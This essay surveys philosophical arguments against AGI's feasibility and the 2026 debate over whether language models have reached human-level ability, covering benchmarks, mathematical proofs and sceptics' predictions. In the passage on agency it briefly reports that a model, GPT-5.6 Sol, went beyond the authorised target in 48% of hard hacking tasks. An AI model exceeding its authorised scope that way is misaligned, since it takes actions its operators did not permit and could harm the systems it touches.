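Gradual replacement of the brain is a harder case for Searle. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing someone's brain cells, a few at a time, with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. The person would go on talking exactly as before, but on Searle's view would eventually stop meaning anything by the words, and nobody else could tell. Natural selection could not have favoured real understanding over a perfect imitation, since the two lead to the same behaviour. Searle could answer that understanding is how brains produce the behaviour. He compared asking whether other materials could produce understanding to asking whether photosynthesis could work with a different chemistry.

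None of this affects what computers can do, so even if Searle's argument is sound, AGI is exactly as feasible as it was before.

For the same reason, better chatbots cannot refute Searle. In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the thought experiment because a program that passed for a Chinese speaker was close to science fiction. Large language models have made such a program more plausible, but Searle assumed fluent conversation from the start. Asking the models whether they understand doesn't settle the question either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT answered in 2024 that it understood English words, then said it lacked genuine comprehension when the questioner brought up Searle. People have written both things many times, and a model trained on their writing can produce either. By 2015 Schank himself had come to believe that no computer understands what people tell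 it.

### The octopus test

Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to get across.
2. A language model trained only on text has access only to form.
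3. Nobody can work out the relation from form alone.
4. Therefore, a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers who live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the things they write about, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

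Searle's room always answers well, but Bender and Koller's octopus fails when someone asks it for help against a bear. Bender and Koller sent a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got no useful advice. Today's chatbots can answer such a request sensibly. A defender of the argument can point out that these chatbots have learned from many texts about bears, while the octopus saw only two people's messages. But if enough text can teach a model to give good advice, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect bad answers. It then raises the same question as the Chinese room, which is whether the model means anything by what it writes.

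The premise that nobody can work out meaning from form is also open to doubt. A version of Guerzhoy's objection to the Ingenia theorem applies, because what a learner can learn from text depends on what the text contains. For example, someone who has never visited a group of towns can use a complete list of the distances between them to map their relative positions accurately, but not to tell which way is north.

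Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that much of meaning consists in how concepts relate to each other. They say researchers must examine a model's internal states to find out whether it has captured these relations, because they cannot tell from its training data.

Relations between concepts still leave open how a word connects to a particular thing in the world. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply an older idea from the philosophy of language to this question. Many people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they got the word from a community that interacts with the trees. A language model gets its words from the same community, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for its words to refer too.

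Even if the octopus argument is sound, it applies only to systems trained solely on text. Bender and Koller allow that other kinds of data could supply what text lacks. Developers now also train models on images and feedback, so the argument does not rule out AGI in general.

### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas thought in 1961 that he had found something people can do and computers cannot. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Their argument relies on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which is about formal systems, meaning sets of axioms and rules that a computer can apply mechanically. If such a system can express basic arithmetic and is consistent, so that it never proves a contradiction, there is a true sentence of arithmetic that it cannot prove. Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How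 I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, summarises the argument, which has roughly these steps:

1. Suppose that some formal system *F* proves exactly what a human mathematician can establish.
2. If *F* is consistent, it cannot prove a certain true sentence, *G*.
3. The mathematician can see that *G* is true.
4. Therefore, *F* does not capture what the mathematician can do. Since *F* could be any formal system, no computer program captures it.

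But the mathematician can see that *G* is true only by knowing that *F* is consistent. Without that knowledge, the mathematician can establish only that *if* *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and *F* can prove this too. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas published.

Nobody knows that human reasoning is consistent. *F* would be far too complicated to check, because it would have to describe everything a mathematician might think of. Mathematicians also make mistakes. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few principles that seemed obvious, until Bertrand Russell showed him in a 1902 letter that they led to a contradiction.

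Unlike the Chinese room, the Lucas–Penrose argument is about performance, since it identifies a sentence that people can supposedly settle but a computer cannot. But the sentence is very unusual. To write it down, a mathematician would need a complete formal description of their own reasoning, which no mathematician has. Gödel's theorem also does not apply to a computer that, like people, sometimes contradicts itself.

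Bishop combines the argument from Gödel with the Chinese room and an argument that computers cannot be conscious. He predicts that a person working with an AI system will always be more powerful than the system alone. Only the argument from Gödel could support this prediction, because a system without understanding or consciousness could still gain nothing from a human partner.

### Skill, context and the body

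Dreyfus's objections concern more ordinary abilities. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, named three that he thought programs left out. "Fringe consciousness" is an awareness of things at the edge of one's attention. People can also tell what is essential in a situation from what is accidental, and they can tolerate ambiguity, for example by acting sensibly on an unclear remark. His argument, including what he added in later books, comes to this:

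1. Intelligent behaviour depends on a sense of what matters in a situation, which people acquire through their bodies, their practice and their culture.
2. Nobody can fully express this sense as facts and rules.
3. A digital computer can use only what someone has expressed as facts and rules.
4. Therefore, digital computers cannot match human intelligence.

Dreyfus left open the possibility that some machine could think. He wrote that significant progress on the harder kinds of intelligent activity would require an entirely different sort of computer, and that the brain was the only existing prototype.

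Cycling is an example of a skill that people cannot express as rules. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebar left and stays upright by riding in a series of small curves. For a given angle of imbalance, the curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. As Fjelland relates, the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out that cyclists don't know this rule and that it would not help them ride better. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules but experts mostly do not. When experts try to state rules for what they do, they fall back to a lower level of skill. The brothers therefore expected programs built from experts' descriptions to perform worse than the experts.

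Dreyfus also criticised how researchers reasoned about progress. They had programmed simple forms of intelligent behaviour and, believing that other forms differed only in complexity, expected the same methods to produce them all. He later compared this to a monkey that climbs a tree and thinks it is on the way to the moon. Seymour Papert of MIT replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (Papert, 1968). Papert had also arranged a chess match in which a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus. Dreyfus, who had mocked the poor play of earlier programs, protested that he had never said a computer could not play chess. Sceptics can also misjudge progress, since a program's present failures do not show what its successors will be unable to do.

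Machine learning undermines the premise that computers can use only explicit facts and rules. Expert Go players often cannot explain why a position is good beyond saying that it has "good shape". AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from 150,000 games between people and then improved by playing against itself. Fjelland accepts that AlphaGo could handle such tacit knowledge, but only in the simplified world of a board game.

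A program that learns from examples can rely on incidental features instead of essential ones. Fjelland describes a system that told huskies from wolves with 90% accuracy by detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures. The example is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers had deliberately chosen pictures that would cause this mistake to see whether people would notice it.

In his 2020 restatement of Dreyfus, Fjelland concentrates on knowledge of causes:

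1. Human-like intelligence requires knowing what causes what.
2. Correlations in data are not enough for this. One must be able to intervene in the world and see what changes.
3. Computers cannot intervene, because they have no bodies and do not live in the world as people do.
4. Therefore, computers cannot have human-like intelligence.

Google's flu tracker shows how correlations can mislead. It estimated the spread of flu from internet searches, and in 2013 it reported twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the official American figures. Some of the searches had probably risen with the winter season rather than with the disease.

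But people learn about many causes without intervening. Fjelland notes that nobody could wait decades for an experiment in which one group took up smoking. Researchers instead compared people with and without lung cancer, and most of us know the result only from reading or hearing about it. Some computer programs do intervene. An AI agent can change a line of code, run the program and check what the change caused, although in a much smaller world than ours. Fjelland could insist that being in the world requires a childhood and a culture, but he would then need to explain why a machine without them could not give equally good answers.

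Fjelland's argument makes testable predictions. He expects computers to fail what Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie call the "mini-Turing test", in which a machine has to answer questions about causes as easily as a three-year-old does. For his wider claim that computers lack understanding, he tested Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won an annual contest for the most human-like program five times. He asked whose hand he would be holding if he shook Mitsuku's hand. It answered correctly but called the question dumb, and could not explain why. Mitsuku worked mainly from handwritten rules, so its failure is poor evidence about systems that learn. If such systems come to answer these questions as well as people do, Fjelland could still say that they don't understand their answers, but he would then be defending Searle's conclusion rather than the claim that AGI is impossible.

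### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, think that Dreyfus was right but that his conclusion needs a mathematical argument. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They are enthusiastic about AI for particular tasks, but they hold that nobody will ever engineer a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow. Slightly condensed, their argument is:

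1. An AGI needs an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. Therefore, AGI is impossible.

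In a complex system of this kind, what happens next can depend on much more than the last few steps, and averages leave out important information. Turbulence in a fluid is one of the simplest examples. Landgrebe and Smith compare building an AGI to building a perpetual motion machine.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that the comparison fails because perpetual motion would violate established laws of physics, while no established law rules out AGI. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean mathematical impossibility, and give as an example Turing's proof that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They offer no such proof themselves. They show at most that no known type of mathematics can fully model complex systems, and then appeal to physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that anyone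 would find a better one. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

Rapaport also rejects the premise that AGI requires an emulation of the brain. In his terminology, emulating something means doing it in the same way, while simulating it means only getting the same results. For example, two programs can sort a list of names alphabetically using quite different steps. An AGI needs to perform within the range of human ability, and its designers may not need to copy how the brain works. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says that the moon can be reached only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. This is the more damaging of the two objections, because it would stand even if somebody proved that a perfect model of the brain is impossible.

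A brain emulation might not need to predict what a particular person will do. Landgrebe and Smith argue that approximate models of complex systems must fail because their results deviate exponentially from reality. Small errors in a weather model also grow until its forecast for a particular day is useless, but the model can still produce realistic weather. An approximate model of a person's brain could likewise drift away from what that person would have thought and still think about as well as they do. Nobody has built such a model, but the growth of errors does not rule it out.

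Landgrebe and Smith often demand more of machines than people can achieve. They want self-driving cars to have the reliability that comes from mathematical proof. Human drivers lack that reliability, and Rapaport suggests counting serious accidents instead.

Unlike Searle's argument, theirs is about performance, so evidence can contradict it. They write that it is impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. They expect conversation machines to answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question and to miss puns. By July 2023 Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though without understanding what it wrote. He adds that people also miss puns and respond badly in emergencies, so a fair test would compare how often people and machines fail.

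## What tests of current systems show about feasibility

In February 2026, four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that today's large language models are AGI by reasonable standards (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). If they are right, the claim that AGI is infeasible is false, although a fully human-like system could still be infeasible.

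### The argument that AGI is already here

Erika Johnson, who described the article for their university, gives the main steps of the argument. Slightly rearranged, they are:

1. General intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. It takes breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance in each of them.
2. It does not take perfection or mastery of every field, which no person has. Nor does it take a human way of thinking.
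3. People judge each other's intelligence by conversation and behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head.
4. By the same standard, the leading language models have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what Alan Turing proposed as a test in 1950. In a 2025 experiment at the same university, judges who chatted by text with a person and a machine took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second tier is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They argue that models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third is too much to ask because hardly any person reaches it.

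Judging from behaviour that something is intelligent is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. No single test is decisive, but Chen and colleagues think the evidence that language models are intelligent is already stronger than the evidence we accept for other people.

They also answer objections, several of which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and its readers quote. Some critics say that intelligence needs a body, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Others complain that models do nothing until someone gives them a task, but the Oracle of Delphi also spoke only when asked. Models confidently assert falsehoods, as do people with false memories. Models also need far more examples than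 a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

### Imitation and mechanism

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that the definition is circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually tasks that require intelligence. He adds that a good imitation of intelligence would also fit the definition, just as fool's gold would count as gold if a miner defined gold as a yellow metal. For Feser, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He thinks computers only imitate this, because they respond to the form of symbols and not to their meaning. He compares them to stage magicians, whose methods could not produce real magic however good the trick.

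This is close to Searle's argument and has the same limitation. Feser accepts that more data and better algorithms will make the imitation more convincing, and in his reply he does not name any task that a computer will never perform. AGI defined by performance could therefore arrive without proving him wrong.

Another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, accepts in the discussion at Daily Nous that people infer intelligence from behaviour, but he argues that a good inference uses all the available information. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but not in a town full of people who make convincing fake fruit. When a person answers a hard question, we know that a human brain produced the answer, but we have no such knowledge about a computer. A large enough table of stored replies would also give good answers without being intelligent.

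Vannacci (2026) raises a related objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter published in *Nature* in April. Vannacci argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, but that we do have one for language models, since engineers built them to predict tokens. On this view, someone would have to show behaviour that this mechanism cannot fully explain to establish AGI.

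Vannacci's test is flawed because knowing how engineers trained a system is different from knowing how it solves a problem. The description "it predicts the next token" applies equally to a model that produces a correct proof and one that produces nonsense. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, told Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Under Vannacci's test, a complete explanation of the brain would also remove the grounds for calling anyone intelligent.

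These exchanges reflect a disagreement about functionalism, the view that a mind is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, observes that Chen and colleagues depend on it. They do need something like it to conclude that the models have minds, but not to show that the models can do the tasks.

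### Whether the models meet the definition

Other critics doubt that the models can do the tasks. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has criticised neural networks for decades, replied in *Nature* and at greater length online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that AGI originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues have replaced this with success on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. Developers can train a model for the test, and it may then do badly on real tasks that differ only slightly. In medicine, for instance, researchers found models that still answered correctly when key inputs were missing, which suggests that the models had not been using those inputs. These models also became unstable after small changes to the questions.

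In another experiment, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final classifications often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts. This objection, unlike Feser's, has practical consequences, because people and models that agree on easy cases for different reasons may disagree on hard ones.

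Chen and colleagues' answer about bodies also has a weakness. Daniel Story, another reader of Daily Nous, noticed that they define AGI by what humans can do, yet call it a human-centred bias to expect human physical skills. A mind in a vat might be very intelligent and still fail their definition. Chen and colleagues could exclude physical skills by saying that these are not cognitive, or that "almost all" tasks allows exceptions, but either choice would make their definition easier to meet.

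Will Conner, in the same discussion, thought they dealt with agency too quickly. He thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when its situation changes, and that comparing a model to an oracle doesn't show otherwise. Agents now choose their own intermediate steps, sometimes badly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when given hacking tasks that were very hard or impossible. It was still pursuing a goal that somebody else had set.

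The question may also have no single answer. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the article, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so a machine can have it in one sense and lack it in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and worse than people in others, in unfamiliar patterns. The results from 2026 fit that description well.

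### From exam problems to open problems

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original, unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. A computer can check the answers. When Epoch introduced it in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. In July 2025 Epoch added a harder level called Tier 4, with 50 problems by professors and postdoctoral researchers, each distilled from several weeks' work. All the models together had solved three of them, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some for decades (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*).

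AI models took 14 months to solve FrontierMath's toughest problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on them in early 2026. By June the company's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the only problem that no model had solved before. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

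These scores call for caution for two reasons. First, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the problems contained more mistakes than expected, and that Epoch corrected 12 and removed 7 in June. That left 43, so each problem counts for more than two percentage points. Second, OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in use, with their solutions. Results from an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, are somewhat reassuring on this point. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, it solved eight problems over two runs, and five of them were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen, so it did better on the hidden problems than on the others.

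Open research problems are better evidence, because no answer exists for a model to memorise. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among *n* points in a plane. In January the mathematician Daniel Litt had rated AI's ability at about the level of a contest problem (Alberto 2026, *The Month AI Conquered Math*). In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions (Understanding AI, *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*).

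On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's model proved that their solutions can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point, which cannot happen in nature. The work took 88 hours. OpenAI certified the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he was using with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denied this, according to Scientific American. OpenAI's proof applies to a fluid subject to a smooth outside force. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge, with a great deal of help from AI, published a stronger proof that does not require such a force.

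Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day, in 17 million lines of Lean code. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some easily described ones, lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros control how prime numbers are distributed. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how members of the Lean community checked the proof in a day. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and separate programs verified the proof itself. Only three months earlier, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had reported that Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a related result in the attempt.

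### How to weigh the mathematical results

The largest batch of results came on 6 October, when OpenAI published solutions to 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that these included 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics on one ranking. The company had tried about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9%, and did not publish which ones its agents failed to solve. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) adds that only 127 of the solutions came with code for checking them. Zvi notes that OpenAI later withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts. However, the agents usually worked from a single prompt and used an average of about three hours' computing per solution, so a greater effort might have solved more problems.

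Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a test with a fixed list of 68 significant Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove them in Lean within a set budget. Astra solved two, which shows how often AI succeeds on a list that somebody else has chosen. The 372 solutions are also real, but they show what AI can do when it may choose its successes from a large pool.

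Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted the first Erdős results because they seemed to be quick recombinations of existing techniques. Some of the later work also fits that description. In October, OpenAI's model proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford found many familiar ideas in the proof that nobody had put together before. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that his first impression of the full proof was that it is completely different. Human mathematicians also work largely by recombining what they know, so anyone making this objection would need to specify how much novelty is enough.

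The Riemann proof was also joint work. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces the announcement, in which Alpöge explains that he chose the starting point, a simple setting where two ideas worked together, and that Claude then far outpaced him. The proof is therefore weaker evidence of what AI can do alone than the October results, even though the theorem is more famous.

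Chen and colleagues made revolutionary discovery their highest tier and said that AGI did not require it. Within ten months AI had produced results that would have established any mathematician's reputation. Sceptics can no longer cite mathematical research as something machines cannot do, but these results do not show whether the same systems are as good at other kinds of work.

### Ability outside mathematics

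In October 2026 Marcus objected that OpenAI had not disclosed how its system produced the mathematical results, so nobody outside the company could know how general the system was. If it relied on methods made for mathematics, its success would be little evidence that it could do well in law or medicine. The same objection applies to any company that publishes results without methods. The undisclosed methods may still be general, but outsiders have to test the models on other work to find out.

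Mathematics is probably a favourable case for AI, because a computer can check each practice proof without a teacher, and much of programming is similar. Wedding plans can't be checked this way, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

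In broad comparisons, an AI system's performance varies somewhat even among technical subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, combined many tests into a single scale, on which Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Results on office work are more mixed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether agents can complete multi-step business tasks across several applications. Astra ranked significantly lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis used a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. It also did worse than Sol on tests of customer service, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents,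 but scored higher on FrontierMath Tier 4, with 97.6% compared with Sol's 83%.

A ranking compares models with each other, not with people, so it cannot show whether models are below human level at office work. But these results do support Quattrociocchi and colleagues' point that a record on one benchmark is a poor guide to performance on another, because a model can improve greatly at mathematics and get worse at something an employer needs.

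### Driving and robots

LeCun's favourite evidence is how easily people learn physical tasks. A 17-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and a ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher without any training. Companies have far more driving data than any teenager, but they have not built a car that learns as quickly or a robot that is as useful around the house. He concludes that current systems lack the model of the world that people and animals acquire early in life.

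He supports this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry around two million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes. A large language model trained on 30 trillion tokens has also received about 10^14 bytes, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read. On this estimate, a child takes in about as much data in a few years of seeing as the model gets from text, and the text leaves out much of what the child sees.

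Driving is no longer a clear example of failure. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by 2025 it operated in several American cities. Researchers at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles of this driving with human driving in the same areas and found that the cars had fewer crashes that caused injuries. The cars have more sensors than a person has, work within mapped areas and can ask remote staff for advice. LeCun is right that the cars did not learn to drive as a teenager does, but a slow learner can still become a good driver, as with Chen and colleagues' chess master.

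Household robots have made less progress. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, although it often made mistakes. When the company 1X began taking orders for a humanoid household robot that October, it planned to have human operators guide the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned. Robots also face a shortage of training data, because no record of people's movements is as large as the record of their writing on the internet.

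LeCun expects a different design to overcome these problems, so they don't directly support the infeasibility claim. But they matter for definitions of AGI that include physical work, because a system could prove theorems, write software and pass every written test and still be unable to do a cleaner's job.

### From a score to an ability

A benchmark score is the share of a set of tasks that a system completed under particular conditions. Drawing conclusions about general ability from it requires assuming that those tasks represent the other tasks of interest and that the conditions resemble normal use.

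People who do well in one mental test tend to do well in others, so an exam can often predict their performance on tasks it doesn't contain. A bar exam, for example, doesn't need to check whether a future lawyer can read a clock. AI systems acquire their abilities differently, so this pattern may not hold for them. If it doesn't, a test designed for people can give misleading results for an AI system even without cheating.

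Test conditions can also greatly affect a system's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. Astra scored 99.9% when OpenAI's own special software connected it to the puzzles, but 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software, according to Live Science. The lower score is probably a better guide to how an ordinary user's version would perform, while the higher one shows what the model can do with the right support.

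Even the higher score would not establish AGI. Greg Kamradt, who leads the foundation behind the benchmark, called Astra a meaningful step towards generalisation but said the foundation was not claiming it was AGI. The puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules, while the real world is more open-ended. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, suspected "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with small changes to the prompts, software or computing power until the score is as high as possible. Live Science notes that Astra scored about the same as OpenAI's previous model on an independent index that combines many tests.

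Failures can be misread in the opposite direction, because a model's failure at a task shows at most that this model, with this prompt and this amount of computing power, could not do it. Claude's failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in August is an example. A genuine success is more informative about feasibility, because it shows that a machine can do the task. No number of failures can show that a task is impossible, so defending the infeasibility claim also requires a general argument like the Ingenia theorem.

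### How sceptics' predictions have turned out

Sceptics have made enough predictions with specific dates to estimate roughly how often they are right. The best-known predictions overrepresent the wrong ones, because people tend to repeat famous mistakes.

| Who and when | Prediction | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Computers will not meet Simon's 1957 forecast of a chess champion within ten years | Right. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
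| Dreyfus, 1965 | Significant progress on the harder kinds of intelligence will need an entirely different sort of computer | Wrong. It came from machine learning on digital computers, though Dreyfus was right that handwritten rules would not be enough |
| LeCun, 2022 | No model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong. Chatbots answered such questions correctly by 2023 |
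| Marcus, 2022 | Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is hitting a wall | Wrong about the pace of progress, partly right about reliability |
| Marcus, 2022 | By 2029 AI will manage at most two of five named tasks | Undecided |
| LeCun, 2023 | Errors will build up in long answers, and only a major redesign can prevent this | Wrong, unless later training methods count as a redesign |
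| Marcus, 2024 | That year will bring no huge advance and no robust cure for made-up facts | Mostly right |
| Van Rooij and colleagues, 2024 | Rigorous tests will reveal large differences between AI systems and people | Right so far, as in the experiment on news sources |
| Van Rooij and colleagues, 2024 | Nobody will build human-like AI in the next few decades | Undecided |

LeCun supported his 2023 prediction with a formula. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irreversibly off course, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* = 0.001 and *n* = 10,000, that is about one in 22,000. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that errors are irreversible turned out to be false. Models can notice a mistake and go back, and agents can run a program to check their work. A single invalid step in the 17 million lines of Lean would have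 made the whole proof fail.

Marcus's five tasks come from a $100,000 bet he offered Elon Musk in 2022. They are following the plot of a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and turning proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The proof task now looks close to being met, if it has not been already, and the cooking task looks the furthest away. Marcus's point about made-up facts has held beyond the year he made it for. On a test by Artificial Analysis, the rate of such errors was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and still 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

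The sceptics were least accurate when they named one thing a machine would never learn, and more accurate when they doubted a schedule or a claim of reliability. That is a reason to distrust new confident claims that AI cannot do a particular task. But people who aren't sceptics have also underestimated AI lately. According to Zvi, a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035.

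Van Rooij and colleagues' longer-term prediction is hard to assess with existing tests, because it concerns reproducing human cognition, while most benchmarks measure whether answers are right. Experiments like the one on news sources come closer to testing it, since they compare people's and models' verdicts and how they reach them.

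## How aiming at strong AI could damage science

If today's AI systems only appear to work like human minds, psychologists who study them to learn about people will draw false conclusions. Van Rooij and Guest see this as a serious danger to their field. Other critics think that aiming at AGI makes AI research less rigorous, or that scientists who rely on AI will publish more but understand less. Each criticism involves several causal steps, and each step needs its own evidence.

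### Making a mind and explaining one

Van Rooij and colleagues trace the danger to a view they call makeism. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, in *Modern Alchemy*, describe it as a family of beliefs that people wrongly derive from the idea that thinking is computation:

- People can rebuild cognition in a computer.
- Rebuilding it is enough to explain it.
- Nobody can explain it without rebuilding it.

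The philosopher Daniel Dennett expressed something like the second belief in 1995, when he described a kind of AI research in which researchers would prove, by building, that they had worked out how the human mechanism works. Another philosopher, Marcin Miłkowski, wrote in 2013 that the only way to be sure of understanding a mechanism is to replicate it in a different medium.

The critics' argument has four links, and each would leave different evidence:

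1. The pursuit of strong AI spreads makeism among psychologists. If so, the view should be more common among those who believe companies' claims about AGI.
2. Makeism leads psychologists to use AI systems as stand-ins for people or as theories of the mind. Makeists should do this more than colleagues who only want to save time and money.
3. The systems differ from people in ways that matter to the research. Comparisons on new questions should show this.
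4. Researchers miss the differences and build on false conclusions. Findings from AI systems should fail when somebody repeats the study with people.

The evidence for the first link, that AGI companies spread makeism, is weak. Guest and colleagues quote many scholars who want to "reverse engineer" the mind, but this only shows that makeism exists. Dennett, for example, was writing decades before ChatGPT. Van Rooij and colleagues say that makeism lost ground after early AI disappointed and has returned with the recent boom. That timing is consistent with the companies having an influence, but better and cheaper models would probably have attracted psychologists anyway.

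### Language models in place of participants

In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues cautiously concluded that language models could replace human participants in psychology experiments for some purposes. They had compared GPT-3.5's moral judgements of 464 scenarios with people's average judgements and found a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also pointed out that a model can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired, which is an argument from convenience that a psychologist could accept without being a makeist.

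A model can match people's average answer and still be a poor substitute for them. Suppose half the participants rate an action 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5. A model that always answers 3 matches the average but gives an answer that no participant gave.

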